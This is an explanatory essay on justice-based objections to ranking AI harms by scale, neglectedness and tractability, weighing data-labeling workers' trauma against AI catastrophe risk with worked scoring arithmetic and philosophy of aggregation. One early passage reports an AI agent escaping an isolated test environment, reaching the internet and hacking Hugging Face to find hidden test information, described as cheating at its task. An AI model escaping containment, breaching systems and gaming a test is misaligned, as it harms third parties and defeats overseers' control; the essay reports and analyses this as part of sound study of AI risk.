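# Justice-based objections to ranking AI harms by scale, neglectedness and tractability

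## AI's production harms and the practice of ranking problems

Justice-based objections to ranking AI harms challenge one way of deciding which problems with artificial intelligence deserve money and work. Effective altruists and many longtermists compare whole problems by how much good an extra unit of effort would do, summed over everyone affected. On that measure, the risk of a catastrophe from AI systems ranks at or near the top. The treatment of people who help make those systems, for instance by labeling violent text for low pay, ranks far below or never enters the comparison. Critics reply that people who rank problems this way overlook what justice demands for those workers, and that no total benefit, however large, can settle which problems deserve priority.

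### Harms of making and harms of running

Production harms come from making AI systems, and include exploitative data work, damage from mining, and the burdens of data centers. Behavior harms are those AI systems cause once they are running, from biased decisions to loss of human control.

The psychological harm to workers in Nairobi who labeled text for OpenAI is an example of a production harm. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that from November 2021 OpenAI sent tens of thousands of text snippets to Sama, an outsourcing firm with staff in Kenya. Some described child sexual abuse, murder and torture in graphic detail. About three dozen data workers (people who label data, rate model outputs or moderate content, usually through a contractor) read and labeled the snippets so that OpenAI could train a detector for such material and build it into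 ChatGPT. One worker had recurring visions after reading a single passage, and all four workers Perrigo interviewed described mental scars. Sama ended the contracts in February 2022, eight months early.

A behavior harm of the sort that worries AI safety researchers occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit known software flaws. OpenAI had loosened the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking. Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that an agent escaped a test environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, in search of hidden information about the test. Experts disagreed over whether to call the agent "rogue". Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, told Stokel-Walker that the system had cheated at a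 task it was given. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organization Apollo Research, thought the word was fair for behavior so far from what OpenAI intended.

By July 22 Hugging Face had disclosed the loss of several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets. The Nairobi project caused more known injury to people. The break-in ranks higher because it is treated as evidence about more capable future systems, and much of the dispute is about how far possible future harm may outweigh an injury that has already happened.

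The two cases also show that an AI system's production and behavior are connected. The Kenyan workers suffered while labeling text so that ChatGPT would produce less violent and sexual content. Their work reduced a behavior harm but involved a production harm, and anyone who counts only what the finished system does will miss the harm to the workers.

Writers on AI often divide its problems into "near-term" and "long-term" ones. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, showed that these labels combine four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are and how extreme they are. None of these questions distinguishes harm done in making an AI system from harm done by running it. Biased decisions by a hiring system and trauma among workers who label training data both count as near-term problems, although only the biased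 decisions come from running the system.

### How AI came to head the list

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find and do what helps others most. It draws much of its inspiration from the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that distance does not weaken a rich person's duty to rescue someone in need. It formed between about 2007 and 2011 around groups that compared charities and groups whose members pledged to donate a share of their income, and it adopted its name in 2011.

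Cause prioritization extends the comparison of charities to whole problems, and tries to identify where extra money or work would do the most good. *Want to do good?*, a guide from the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, compares problems by how large, how neglected and how solvable they are. It credits the approach to Open Philanthropy, a large foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, and to the Global Priorities Institute, a research group at Oxford. The case for using numbers is that intuition is known to handle scale poorly. In one study, people offered about the same sum to save 2,000 birds from oil spills as to save 200,000. 80,000 Hours warns that people who trust such intuitions may spend their careers on the moral equivalent of unplugging phone chargers to fight climate change.

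Two further ideas led people using this method to focus on AI. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term existential risk its standard meaning, a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's potential. Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Philosophers at Oxford coined the word around 2017, and William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* brought it to general readers in 2022. If future people matter as much as present ones, and there may be vastly more of them, then extinction is a far greater loss than the deaths of everyone now alive.

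Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) set out at book length how a highly capable machine might escape human control. 80,000 Hours has considered AI the world's most pressing problem since 2016, and 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* rests the present case on five claims:

- People will probably build advanced systems with long-term goals.
- Such systems may be inclined to seek power over humanity.
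- They could succeed, with catastrophic results.
- People might build them without enough safeguards, despite the risks.
- Work on the problem is neglected and tractable.

The claim that a danger is neglected and tractable turns a warning about it into a priority, since extra money would be wasted on a danger nobody could reduce. Sadoff notes in *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area* that by 2018 the organization was ranking AI above global health, which fed an older complaint that effective altruists were indifferent to rights, equality and justice.

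In 2020, the most respected estimate put transformative AI about three decades away. Häggström (2024) observed in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that by mid-2024 many estimates had fallen to less than ten years, and he proposed dropping the phrase "long-term".

### The exclusion argument

Critics object to reasoning that starts from the premise that AI safety is mainly about keeping very capable AI systems from causing a catastrophe.

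1. Money, skilled work and public attention for dealing with AI's harms are scarce.
2. They should go where they do the most good, summed over everyone affected.
3. Production harms are smaller in total than the harm to be expected from an AI catastrophe.
4. So AI safety may leave production harms out.

Premise 3 does not depend on longtermism, because a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing all eight billion people now alive already amounts to 80 million expected deaths. One effective altruist, commenting on the forum post *Simplify EA pitches to holy shit x risk*, likewise remarked that the existential-risk argument can work without the longtermist one. Refuting longtermism is therefore not enough to refute the exclusion argument.

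The argument has gaps even without objections based on justice. Premise 2 concerns what an extra unit of effort achieves, while premise 3 compares the sizes of two problems. Extra effort on a huge problem can achieve little if the problem is intractable or already gets a lot of attention. The formula of scale, neglectedness and tractability is meant to bridge that gap. A lower rank also doesn't mean that a problem should get no resources, so someone could accept premises 1 to 3 and conclude only that production harms should get fewer.

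The conclusion also has a harmless reading, in which safety researchers leave the problems of data work to labor lawyers and unions, as heart surgeons leave cancer to oncologists. This division of labor does not depend on which harm is bigger. It becomes objectionable when the people who divide the work also direct funding and attention, and nobody takes up the problems they leave.

The little evidence available suggests that attention to one field does not necessarily drain attention from another. Häggström describes two preliminary studies. Grunewald (2023) found that several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics, the field that studies present-day problems such as bias and privacy, rose substantially over the rest of 2023 after a surge of news about existential risk that spring. In an experiment by Friedrich (2023), people who first read about AI safety concerns gave more support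 to work on AI ethics. Too much else happened in 2023 for the first study to establish a cause, and neither study examined data work separately. Still, they weaken the strict form of premise 1, which holds that every hour spent on one cause is taken from the other.

### Who holds it

It is hard to find anyone who has defended all four steps in print. Häggström set out to describe a quarrel in which AI ethicists and AI safety researchers each told the other to step aside, but found that such calls came overwhelmingly from the ethicists. From the safety side he found the occasional snide remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and comparisons such as one by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Hinton called the possible replacement of humans as the "apex intelligence" a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but said in the same sentence that these "are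 happening now and need to be confronted urgently". So Hinton accepts a claim similar to premise 3, but about two kinds of behavior harm, and rejects the conclusion. Häggström is a participant in the quarrel and places himself mostly on the safety side, so his survey is not neutral, but he reports that the result went against his expectation.

Other statements each supply only one premise. Prunkl and Whittlestone report that some researchers with a long-term focus have suggested that the problems they work on are far more important than near-term ones. Their paper also quotes Open Philanthropy as saying that, all else equal, it is more interested in developments that would affect "more people and more deeply". This is close to premise 2 and contains nothing about labor.

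The closest thing to an open argument about a production harm concerns data centers. Andy Masley, an effective altruist who writes about AI's environmental effects, argued in 2026 that the public backlash against data centers is neutral to somewhat negative for AI safety. He wrote that public attention is scarce, and that a politician who has backed a ban on new data centers may feel no need to regulate the models. This reasoning relies on premise 1. But Masley's main complaint is that much of the backlash rests on false statistics about water and energy, which differs from accepting that a harm is real and ranking it low. He calls his opinions "not-super-confident", and in the essay he discusses buildings and electricity without claiming that the suffering of data workers matters less.

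The remaining issue is that some effective altruist writing leaves the harms of producing AI out of its main examples of AI problems. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Near-term AI ethics* gives the examples of data privacy, algorithmic bias, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, which all concern what AI does or what people do with it. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, a memo urging the movement to expand well beyond traditional AI safety, lists neglected areas, but the first are AI welfare, AI character, AI persuasion and the concentration of human power, not the production of AI.

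Yet effective altruists are not the only ones accused of overlooking data workers. In *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence*, Williams, Miceli and Gebru make the same complaint about AI ethics, whose researchers, they write, have mostly worked on removing bias from data and on making models transparent and fair. Häggström's list of typical AI ethics topics includes the carbon footprint of AI systems but not the people who label the data. If a field that mostly rejects the ranking has also overlooked data workers, the ranking cannot fully explain the omission. Habit, distance and the invisibility of contractors probably explain much of it. The evidence of omission is also thin, since it consists of definitions and lists of topics rather than counts of grants or papers, which would be much stronger. The exclusion argument is best treated as a reconstruction of the reasoning someone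 would need to justify the omission, whether or not anyone reasoned that way.

### Four objections and the premises they attack

Some critics of AI safety reject premise 3 on factual grounds. Williams and her co-authors call superintelligent machines with their own agency "far from reality" and say that talk of them distracts the public from an exploited workforce. The first claim is much harder to defend given what AI agents can do in 2026. It also isn't an objection based on justice, since effective altruists' own method would give them reason to drop the catastrophe if it were a fantasy. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists the likelihood of uncontrollable AI and values as separate root disagreements between the AI safety and AI ethics camps. It describes AI safety research as expressing mainly utilitarian values, which favor the greatest number,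 and AI ethics as giving priority to those who carry the heaviest burdens. It also warns that the camps are stereotypes and that real people hold a mixture of views. AlgorithmWatch takes a mixed position in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), treating long-term risks seriously but refusing to make artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in all areas) the sole focus.

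The objections from justice are meant to hold even if the danger is real. There are four of them.

The objection from the separateness of persons is that one person's gain does not make up for another person's loss, though a gain might make up for a loss within a single life, so the summing in premise 2 misdescribes what is at stake. The objection from identifiable victims targets premise 3: known people who are suffering now have a stronger claim to help than their small share of an expected total suggests. The objection from unequal costs and benefits also concerns premise 2, which leaves out who caused a harm and who profits from it. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Kypraiou and colleagues, 2025) describes how data work has moved to the Global South, and to Africa in particular, under precarious conditions. Most of the profit goes elsewhere. If the companies owe those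 workers something, the money is not free to go wherever it does the most good. The objection from ideology, which critics such as Alice Crary, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make in different forms, is that the whole argument presents a political outlook as neutral arithmetic. It applies most directly to premise 1, where the scarcity of money for data workers appears as a plain fact, although the companies that could pay them more have chosen not to.

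A critic may accept any one of these objections and reject the rest. An economist who adds up harms across people can still hold that OpenAI owes compensation to the labelers in Nairobi. A philosopher who refuses to add them up may still put extinction first, because each person who died in it would lose as much as anyone can. Someone who thinks longtermism serves the interests of rich technologists could redo the calculations with better inputs and find that the ranking hardly changes.

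## How the scale, neglectedness and tractability formula ranks production harms

Effective altruists use a formula to estimate the value of extra effort on a problem from its scale, neglectedness and tractability. Anyone can apply it to data work, but the result depends heavily on a few inputs that are easy to miss.

### The formula and its scores

Holden Karnofsky developed the three factors around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum's *ITN framework* (the initials stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness). In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, turned them into an equation. 80,000 Hours uses that version and calls the factors scale, solvability and neglectedness:

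(good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra person or dollar)

When the three factors are multiplied, the percentage of the problem solved and the percentage increase in resources cancel. That leaves good done per extra person or dollar, which is what premise 2 of the exclusion argument is about. Splitting this quantity into factors is useful because hardly anyone could guess directly how much good $1,000 does against the risk of extinction, but many people could say something about how bad extinction would be and how much money the field already has.

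In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, scale is the good that would come of solving the whole problem. Solvability is the share of the problem that doubling the effort would solve. Neglectedness depends on how much effort the problem already gets, since an extra dollar increases a small budget by a larger percentage. The doubling test dates from a 2017 rewrite. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, the organization also stopped counting effort that helps with a problem only by accident.

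Neglectedness matters because people take the best opportunities first, so further work on a problem has diminishing returns. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* treats these returns as roughly logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of effort solves about the same share of a problem. Doubling a $10 billion field costs ten times as much as doubling a $1 billion field, so each additional dollar in the larger field achieves about a tenth as much.

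Because problems differ by factors of thousands, 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two more points mean a tenfold increase. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so users add the three scores instead of multiplying the factors. The main columns of the published rubric are below. A QALY, or quality-adjusted life year, is a year of life weighted by how healthy it is.

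| Score | Scale: QALYs saved each year | Scale: cut in extinction risk | Neglectedness: direct annual spending | Solvability: share solved by doubling effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | – | 10% | – | – |
| 14 | 1 billion | 1% | – | – |
| 12 | 100 million | 0.1% | $100,000 or less | – |
| 10 | 10 million | 0.01% | $1 million | – |
| 8 | 1 million | 0.001% | $10 million | 100% |
| 6 | 100,000 | 0.0001% | $100 million | 10% |
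| 4 | 10,000 | 0.00001% | $1 billion | 1% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.000001% | $10 billion | 0.1% |
| 0 | 100 | 0.0000001% | $100 billion | 0.01% |

### A worked comparison

The inputs in this example are assumptions, chosen to show how the arithmetic works. Nobody has measured them.

Suppose data workers lose 100,000 QALYs a year because of their work, as they would if a million of them each lost a tenth of a healthy year. That gives 6 points for scale. Suppose also that donors and governments spend $10 million a year on the problem (8 points for neglectedness) and that doubling this spending would solve 10% of it (6 points for tractability). The total is 20.

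Suppose solving the problem of AI extinction risk would lower the chance of extinction by 10 percentage points, which gives 16 points for scale. Direct spending is $100 million a year (6 points), and doubling it would solve 1% of the problem (4 points), for a total of 26. A gap of 6 points is a factor of 1,000.

Calculating in dollars gives the same result. Another $10 million for data work saves 10,000 QALYs a year, or one for every $1,000. The rubric lists no QALY figure for a 10% cut in extinction risk, but extending the column upward gives 10 billion a year. Spending another $100 million to solve 1% of that problem would save one QALY for every dollar.

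80,000 Hours has reasonable confidence in a ranking when two problems differ by 4 points or more, and regards a difference of 3 or less as closer to a tie. A gap of 6 is well above that threshold, and is about as large as one the organization once published. Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* reports that the organization's 2016 scores put AI risk over a thousand times above health in developing countries. 80,000 Hours does not take such multiples literally, because a very high score may contain a mistake, and work on a problem that looks minor may turn out to be useful in unforeseen ways.

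### What current spending does to the gap

The $100 million figure for AI is badly out of date. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. Other funders have grown too. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists expected 2026 funding from 13 funders that adds up to about $1.85 billion, though some money is counted twice, some figures are guesses, and Coefficient Giving's entry also covers other catastrophic risks. Even a cautious figure of $1 billion lowers AI's neglectedness score from 6 to 4 and its total from 26 to 24.

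Nobody seems to have published a total for data workers. The grants that can be identified are small:

- The Ford Foundation gave Foxglove, a British legal group, $400,000 for its Tech Worker Justice Lab in 2023 and 2024. A second Ford Foundation grant provides $460,000 for 2025 and 2026, partly for a fellowship.
- DAIR, the research institute Timnit Gebru founded, received $800,000 over 22 months from 2025, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*. That money supports all of DAIR's work, most of which is not about data workers.
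- Omidyar Network's *Introducing the initiatives supported by the Data Empowerment Fund* describes a project with the African Content Moderators Union to build a database of the companies that outsource work to Kenya.

Larger sums go to related work. Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) includes workers' rights among its topics, alongside journalism, education and democratic institutions. Governments also provide some funding. GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026) comes from a project on AI labor that the German development agency runs with the Aapti Institute. Still, the lead researcher of the Data Workers' Inquiry, which pays data workers to study their own workplaces, recalled that raising money for it "was not easy" and that skeptical funders nodded politely until they realized it was not another "responsible AI" project.

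A fair guess at total spending is a few million dollars a year, though it could be $1 million. 80,000 Hours assumes at least $1 million for any problem unless someone has searched thoroughly, because even obscure problems usually have some group working on them. At $1 million, data work scores 10 for neglectedness instead of 8.

| Assumptions | Data work | AI extinction risk | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
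| Original example | 20 | 26 | 1,000 times |
| AI spending is $1 billion | 20 | 24 | 100 times |
| Data-work spending is also only $1 million | 22 | 24 | 10 times |
| Doubling that $1 million solves only 1% of the harm | 20 | 24 | 100 times |

Updating both budgets shrinks AI's lead from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 10, which is a close call by 80,000 Hours' standard. But this assumes that an extra million dollars would solve a tenth of the problem, which would mean saving a QALY for every $100 (last row). The best global health charities save a child's life for about $3,000, or roughly $60 per QALY at 50 healthy years a life. An extra million might do nearly as well if it funded a successful lawsuit that changed pay and counseling across the industry. But nobody has tested anything of the kind, and 80,000 Hours warns that solvability is usually the hardest factor to score. If 10% is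 too hopeful, the gap returns to 4 points.

AI's score has fallen, but it would still earn 6 points in the rubric's column for staff, because 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number of people researching AI alignment and control at around 1,000. The rubric uses whichever column gives the lower score, since that is where most of the resources are. However, Coefficient Giving reports that staff time is its main constraint and that promising projects outnumber the people to do them. AI safety may therefore be less neglected for a donor than for someone choosing a career.

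### The exchange rate between extinction and health

In the original example, data work scores 2 points higher than AI on both neglectedness and solvability. AI ranks higher overall only because of scale, where it leads by 10 points, or a factor of 100,000. The size of that lead depends on how many years of healthy life are counted as equal to a given cut in the risk of extinction.

In the rubric, cutting extinction risk by 1% is worth the same as saving a billion QALYs every year, or ending extreme poverty. By this measure, ending the data-work harm in the example would be worth as much as lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million. 80,000 Hours calls the trade-offs between columns "extremely uncertain" and describes its figures as judgment calls that are hard to explain in full and no longer quite match its latest thinking. A later section covers whether such a choice is ideological.

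As a check on the rate, we can count only people alive today, which gives 80 million lives for each percentage point of extinction risk. A cut of 10 percentage points would then save 800 million lives, or about 40 billion QALYs at 50 per life. Suppose also that fixing data work would save its 100,000 QALYs every year for fifty years, or 5 million in total. AI extinction risk would then be 8,000 times larger in scale, rather than 100,000 times.

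With future people excluded, AI still leads by a factor of 80 on the original budgets. On the current budgets, data work pulls slightly ahead if doubling its $1 million budget would solve 10% of the harm, but AI leads by a factor of 8 if doubling it would solve only 1%. So AI stays ahead if we only exclude future people or only update the budgets, but it may not if we do both.

Counting future people in full has the opposite effect. 80,000 Hours offers the deliberately oversimplified figure of a million future generations, one per century for 100 million years. Giving each of them the same weight as the present generation could raise AI's score by up to 12 points, and no plausible change to the other inputs would close that gap. The rubric's own rate is much closer to the rate that ignores the future.

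People argue most about the probability of a catastrophe, but it affects AI's score less than one might expect. The example assumes that solving the problem would remove 10 percentage points of risk, so the risk must be at least that high. If the risk is 5%, roughly the median estimate for an extremely bad outcome in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the score falls by only 0.6 points. At 1% it falls by 2 points, the same as when funding grew tenfold.

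### Where a problem begins and ends

"Data work" could mean trauma among content moderators in Nairobi, or every problem faced by people who label data anywhere. 80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones. Malaria, for example, looks more pressing than global health as a whole because it is an especially promising area within global health. A motivated person could therefore make a problem look more or less pressing by changing how it is defined.

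An advocate for data workers could easily raise their score by defining the problem more narrowly. Suppose moderators of the most violent material suffer a tenth of the total harm but receive a hundredth of the original $10 million. If their situation is treated as a separate problem and solvability stays the same, it loses 2 points for scale and gains 4 for neglectedness, so it scores 22 instead of 20. The higher score may be legitimate, since money may well do more good where the harm is concentrated and help is scarce. But comparing it with the score for AI safety as a whole is misleading, because some part of AI safety would probably also score above the average for its field.

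Broad definitions can also inflate a score, through what *ITN 201*, a critique by the forum writer Lizka, calls a "cause-stuffing pump". The critique starts from a rule of thumb that tractability rarely differs between problems by more than a factor of 100. Thomas Kwa argued for such a limit in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022). Under logarithmic returns, a problem ten times less tractable than normal would need ten doublings of effort, about a thousandfold increase, to make the progress that one doubling normally brings, and few problems seem that hard to make progress on.

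Suppose a project to vaccinate 100 people is redefined to include another 100,000 who live in a war zone and are almost impossible to reach. Its scale grows about a thousandfold. Neglectedness hardly changes, because nobody was spending much on the extra people. By the rule of thumb, tractability falls by at most a factor of 100. The project now looks at least ten times better, although the next dollar would still go to the same 100 people.

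This kind of error can affect estimates of AI risk. Lizka doubts that any amount of technical alignment research could bring the danger from rogue AI agents close to zero. A calculation that credits the research with removing the entire danger, but counts only the money spent on research, overstates what another dollar can do. For the same reason, an accurate count of AI safety spending would include relevant work by governments and by AI companies' own safety teams.

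The data-work estimate has the same weakness. It compares all the harm with a few grants that have "tech worker" in the title, while unions and labor inspectors may be doing more for the same people without using that label. 80,000 Hours leaves such indirect effort out of neglectedness and expects users to lower the solvability score instead, which works only if they remember to.

Lizka trusts the formula most for comparing narrow, well-defined problems of a similar kind, such as malaria and diabetes. Comparing counseling for moderators with human extinction is very different from that. Such comparisons risk what *ITN 201* calls "conclusion-laundering", in which writers turn their existing opinions into numbers and then present the results as if they were independent evidence. The worked example is open to the same suspicion, since anyone who disliked its result could have picked other inputs.

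### The dispute over neglectedness

Some effective altruists think their movement gives neglectedness too much weight. One complaint is that people dismiss a serious problem such as climate change solely because it is not neglected. The formula also breaks down when nobody is working on a problem, because the percentage increase from the first dollar is infinite.

A deeper objection is that neglectedness assumes diminishing returns. That assumption is reasonable for malaria drugs, which go first to the places that need them most, but less plausible for a problem where the work brings no benefit until it is complete. If a half-finished method for controlling advanced AI protects nobody, the thousandth researcher may be worth as much as the tenth, and the growth in AI safety funding is no reason to rank the problem lower. William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have since proposed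 replacing neglectedness with "leverage", a factor that also covers constant and increasing returns.

For data workers, the problem arises at low levels of funding. 80,000 Hours accepts that returns can increase while fewer than about 100 people work on an issue, which may well be true of advocacy for data workers. A lawyer may achieve very little without an organizer to find witnesses, and a union needs members before it can bargain. In that case, the 2 points that data work gained from its tiny budget are partly unwarranted, and the first few million dollars would have to arrive together to do much good.

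Neglectedness is also a good sign only if others ignore the problem for bad reasons. Data work meets this condition. Contractors' staff are far from the product's users, and 80,000 Hours itself observes that attention goes to relatable victims in the news and to people nearby. Nobody seems to have looked closely at the problem and concluded that money can't help.

Dropping neglectedness from the formula would widen AI's lead over data work, however, because it is one of the two factors on which data work scores higher. With the current budgets, neglectedness gives data work an advantage of 6 points. Without it, AI would lead by 8 points, a factor of 10,000. Someone who wants production harms to rank higher has more reason to dispute the exchange rate than the use of neglectedness.

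### Missing entries

The formula adds up harm across people, so very different situations can get the same score. In the example, a million workers each lose a tenth of a healthy year. If 2,000 workers instead died each year, each losing 50 healthy years, the loss would still be 100,000 QALYs and the score would still be 6. The next section discusses whether it is right to add up harms this way.

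Some of data workers' complaints would hardly affect the score. In the rubric's income column, a $300 million rise in income for the poorest 2 billion people also scores 6. If a million data workers belonged to that group and each lost $300 a year to underpayment, their lost pay would count for as much as their lost health. But the instructions are to score only the column with the largest effect, so workers who are both traumatized and underpaid would get 6 points, the same as if they were only one or the other. Adding the losses together would raise the score by just 0.6, so the rule makes little difference to the score, but this shows how coarse the scale is.

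The formula also does not account for who caused a harm or who profits from it. An earthquake and an employer that cause equal suffering get the same score for scale. The cause can still affect the other two factors, sometimes perversely. If a company refuses to pay for counseling, the problem becomes more neglected and so more attractive to donors, who would then be paying in the company's place. If the company fights its moderators in court, progress gets harder, so tractability falls and the workers rank lower.

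### A guide to the next dollar

Defenders can answer that these gaps are deliberate, because the formula is a rough guide for someone deciding how to use a little money or a career. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* stresses that the organization ranks problems "on the margin", given how the rest of society spends its resources. The ranking doesn't cover what an AI company owes the people who labeled its data. A hospital's triage rules likewise don't settle who should pay for a car crash, and people don't consider that a flaw.

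The formula is also more flexible than its critics sometimes suggest. 80,000 Hours invites people with different values to use a different definition of scale, and a later section reweights the scores on that basis. It also allows up to 4 extra points for personal fit, equivalent to a factor of 100. With the current budgets, a Kenyan labor lawyer with no aptitude for computer science could therefore score data work at 26 and AI at 24, so working with the moderators' union would rank higher.

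The formula also suggests how much a lower-ranked problem should get. Under logarithmic returns, a group that controlled all the money would divide it in proportion to scale times solvability. In Kwa's example, a cause 300 times larger than another but 100 times less tractable should get three times the resources. By that rule, and at the rubric's exchange rate, data work should get one dollar for every 10,000 spent on AI extinction risk, or $100,000 a year if extinction risk gets $1 billion. Counting only people now alive, data work should get about one dollar for every 800, or $1.25 million. Data workers may already receive that much. The formula therefore supports giving them some money, but on these inputs not much more than that.

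The reply about margins applies better to individual donors than to the largest funders, who can decide whether a small field exists at all. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety and related work. That averages more than $11 million a day, compared with the $10 million a year assumed for data work in the original example.

The reply is weakest for the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Manifund expects it to give about $250 million in 2026 for work on AI risks. The labelers in Nairobi are more than just another good cause for its staff to consider, because part of the foundation's money comes from the company whose product those workers helped to make.

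## The separateness of persons and the limits of adding up harms

Ranking harms by scale, neglectedness and tractability relies on aggregation, adding up gains and losses across different people to judge which option is better. Many philosophers think that some of these sums should carry no moral weight. Their arguments make a good case against trading a worker's trauma for the small comforts of millions of AI users, but offer much weaker support for prioritizing preventing that trauma over preventing a large number of deaths.

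### Rawls and Nozick

John Rawls gave the objection its best-known form in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He was attacking utilitarianism, which holds that a society is rightly ordered when its institutions produce the greatest total satisfaction. Rawls thought this idea appeals to us because of how we reason about a single life. A person can sensibly accept a loss now for a larger gain later, and utilitarianism lets society set one member's loss against another's gain in the same way. Rawls pictured a perfectly sympathetic spectator who feels everyone's desires as if they were the spectator's own and then satisfies as many as possible. The spectator experiences all the gains and losses as one person's, though they fall on different people, and so Rawls concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

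Robert Nozick's version, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), objects to using people for the general benefit. A person sacrificed in this way has only one life and gets nothing that makes up for the sacrifice.

Nozick's and Rawls's complaints are different, and they apply to different people in the AI case. A donor who pays for alignment research instead of counseling isn't using the moderators. If anyone used them, it was the companies that had them read descriptions of child abuse, and a later section discusses what employers owe. Tomlin (2017) also points out in *On Limited Aggregation* that a donor can add up harms when choosing whom to rescue and still refuse to harm one person for the sake of others. So Nozick's complaint has little effect on the ranking of problems. Rawls's complaint is about adding up harms at all, which premise 2 of the exclusion argument relies on.

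### Compensation, replaceability and numbers

Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, find three charges that often go under this one name.

One form of the separateness-of-persons objection is that nobody compensates the loser. If I put up with a painful visit to the dentist, I get the healthy teeth, but if a moderator puts up with trauma so that strangers can have a cleaner chatbot, the strangers get the benefit. Utilitarians reply that the strangers are also separate people with only one life each, and that nobody can expect to veto every trade-off that goes against them. Anyone who supports taxing the rich to help the poor already accepts some uncompensated losses, and Rawls's own theory requires them. The objection also doesn't help a donor choose between causes, because whichever one they fund, somebody else goes without and receives nothing in return.

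Another objection is that adding up harms treats people as interchangeable. Chappell and Meissner imagine Connie, who has enough anti-venom to save only one of two poison victims. Because total well-being will be the same either way, she feels no more torn than if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Her attitude is wrong, but a utilitarian doesn't have to share it. An art lover can value each painting in a collection separately, smother a fire with one to save five others, and still regret losing it. A utilitarian can value people separately in the same way. A grantmaker who thinks of data workers only as 100,000 QALYs in a spreadsheet has the same fault as Connie. Regretting what happens to them would correct this fault without changing the ranking.

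The third objection is that many small gains should not be able to outweigh one grave loss. It is the only one of the three that could change the ranking.

### The Transmitter Room

The standard example comes from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram, 2006) reproduces it in full. Equipment in the transmitter room of a television station has mashed Jones's hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks. To free him, the station must go off the air for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that many people are watching. The match has an hour left, and his injury won't get worse if he waits.

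Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones now, and his wider theory explains why. It makes an act wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* stresses that people may object to a principle only on their own behalf, never for a group. Applied to Jones, the reasoning goes like this:

1. A principle that told the station to wait would leave Jones with an hour of severe pain, and he has a strong objection to it.
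2. A principle that told the station to rescue him would cost each viewer fifteen minutes of football, and each viewer has a weak objection.
3. The viewers can't pool their objections, because no single viewer loses more than fifteen minutes.
4. A reasonable viewer, seeing what Jones faces, withdraws the objection, so the station should rescue him.

The size of the audience never enters into it.

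Not everyone shares the intuition. In a partly joking post, Bertram thought the example failed as an appeal to common moral convictions. A reader replied more seriously that Jones suffers a harm while the viewers only miss a benefit, so our reaction may have little to do with how many people are affected.

Derek Parfit, a philosopher who long defended adding up benefits, offered another explanation: Jones may come first because he is much worse off than the viewers, and the worse off have priority. Chappell and Meissner describe a case in which the two explanations give different answers. We can give five more years of life to each of a million children with cancer, or fifty more years to one adult. The adult has the most to gain, so anyone who always satisfies the strongest individual claim must help the adult. Giving priority to the worse off favors the children, which seems plainly right.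 A weakness of Parfit's explanation is that a large enough audience will still outweigh Jones's pain unless his pain gets infinite weight.

### Taurek and the coin

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, went further and denied that numbers matter even when everyone stands to lose the same thing. Six people will die without a drug. One of them, David, needs all of it, and each of the other five needs a fifth. Most people would save the five. Taurek would flip a coin, even if the choice were between David and fifty people.

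Taurek starts from a case where David owns a drug that could save either him or five other people. Surely David may take it himself without wronging anyone. If David may put his own survival first, Taurek argues, then another owner of the drug who cares about David may give it to him, so nobody has a duty to save the five. If someone tells David that five deaths are worse than one, he can ask, "Worse for whom?" Each of the five would lose one life, as David would, so the outcome is no worse for any one of them than David's death would be for him. If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects, Taurek would save five and let one burn, because together the five are worth more to him. With people, he cares about what each person would lose by dying, and no single person suffers the combined loss.

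Lang and Lawlor (2016), in *Numbers Scepticism, Equal Chances and Pluralism*, argue that readers often take Taurek's view to be stricter than it is. Taurek thinks equal chances are all-important, but he does not say that every rescuer must provide them.

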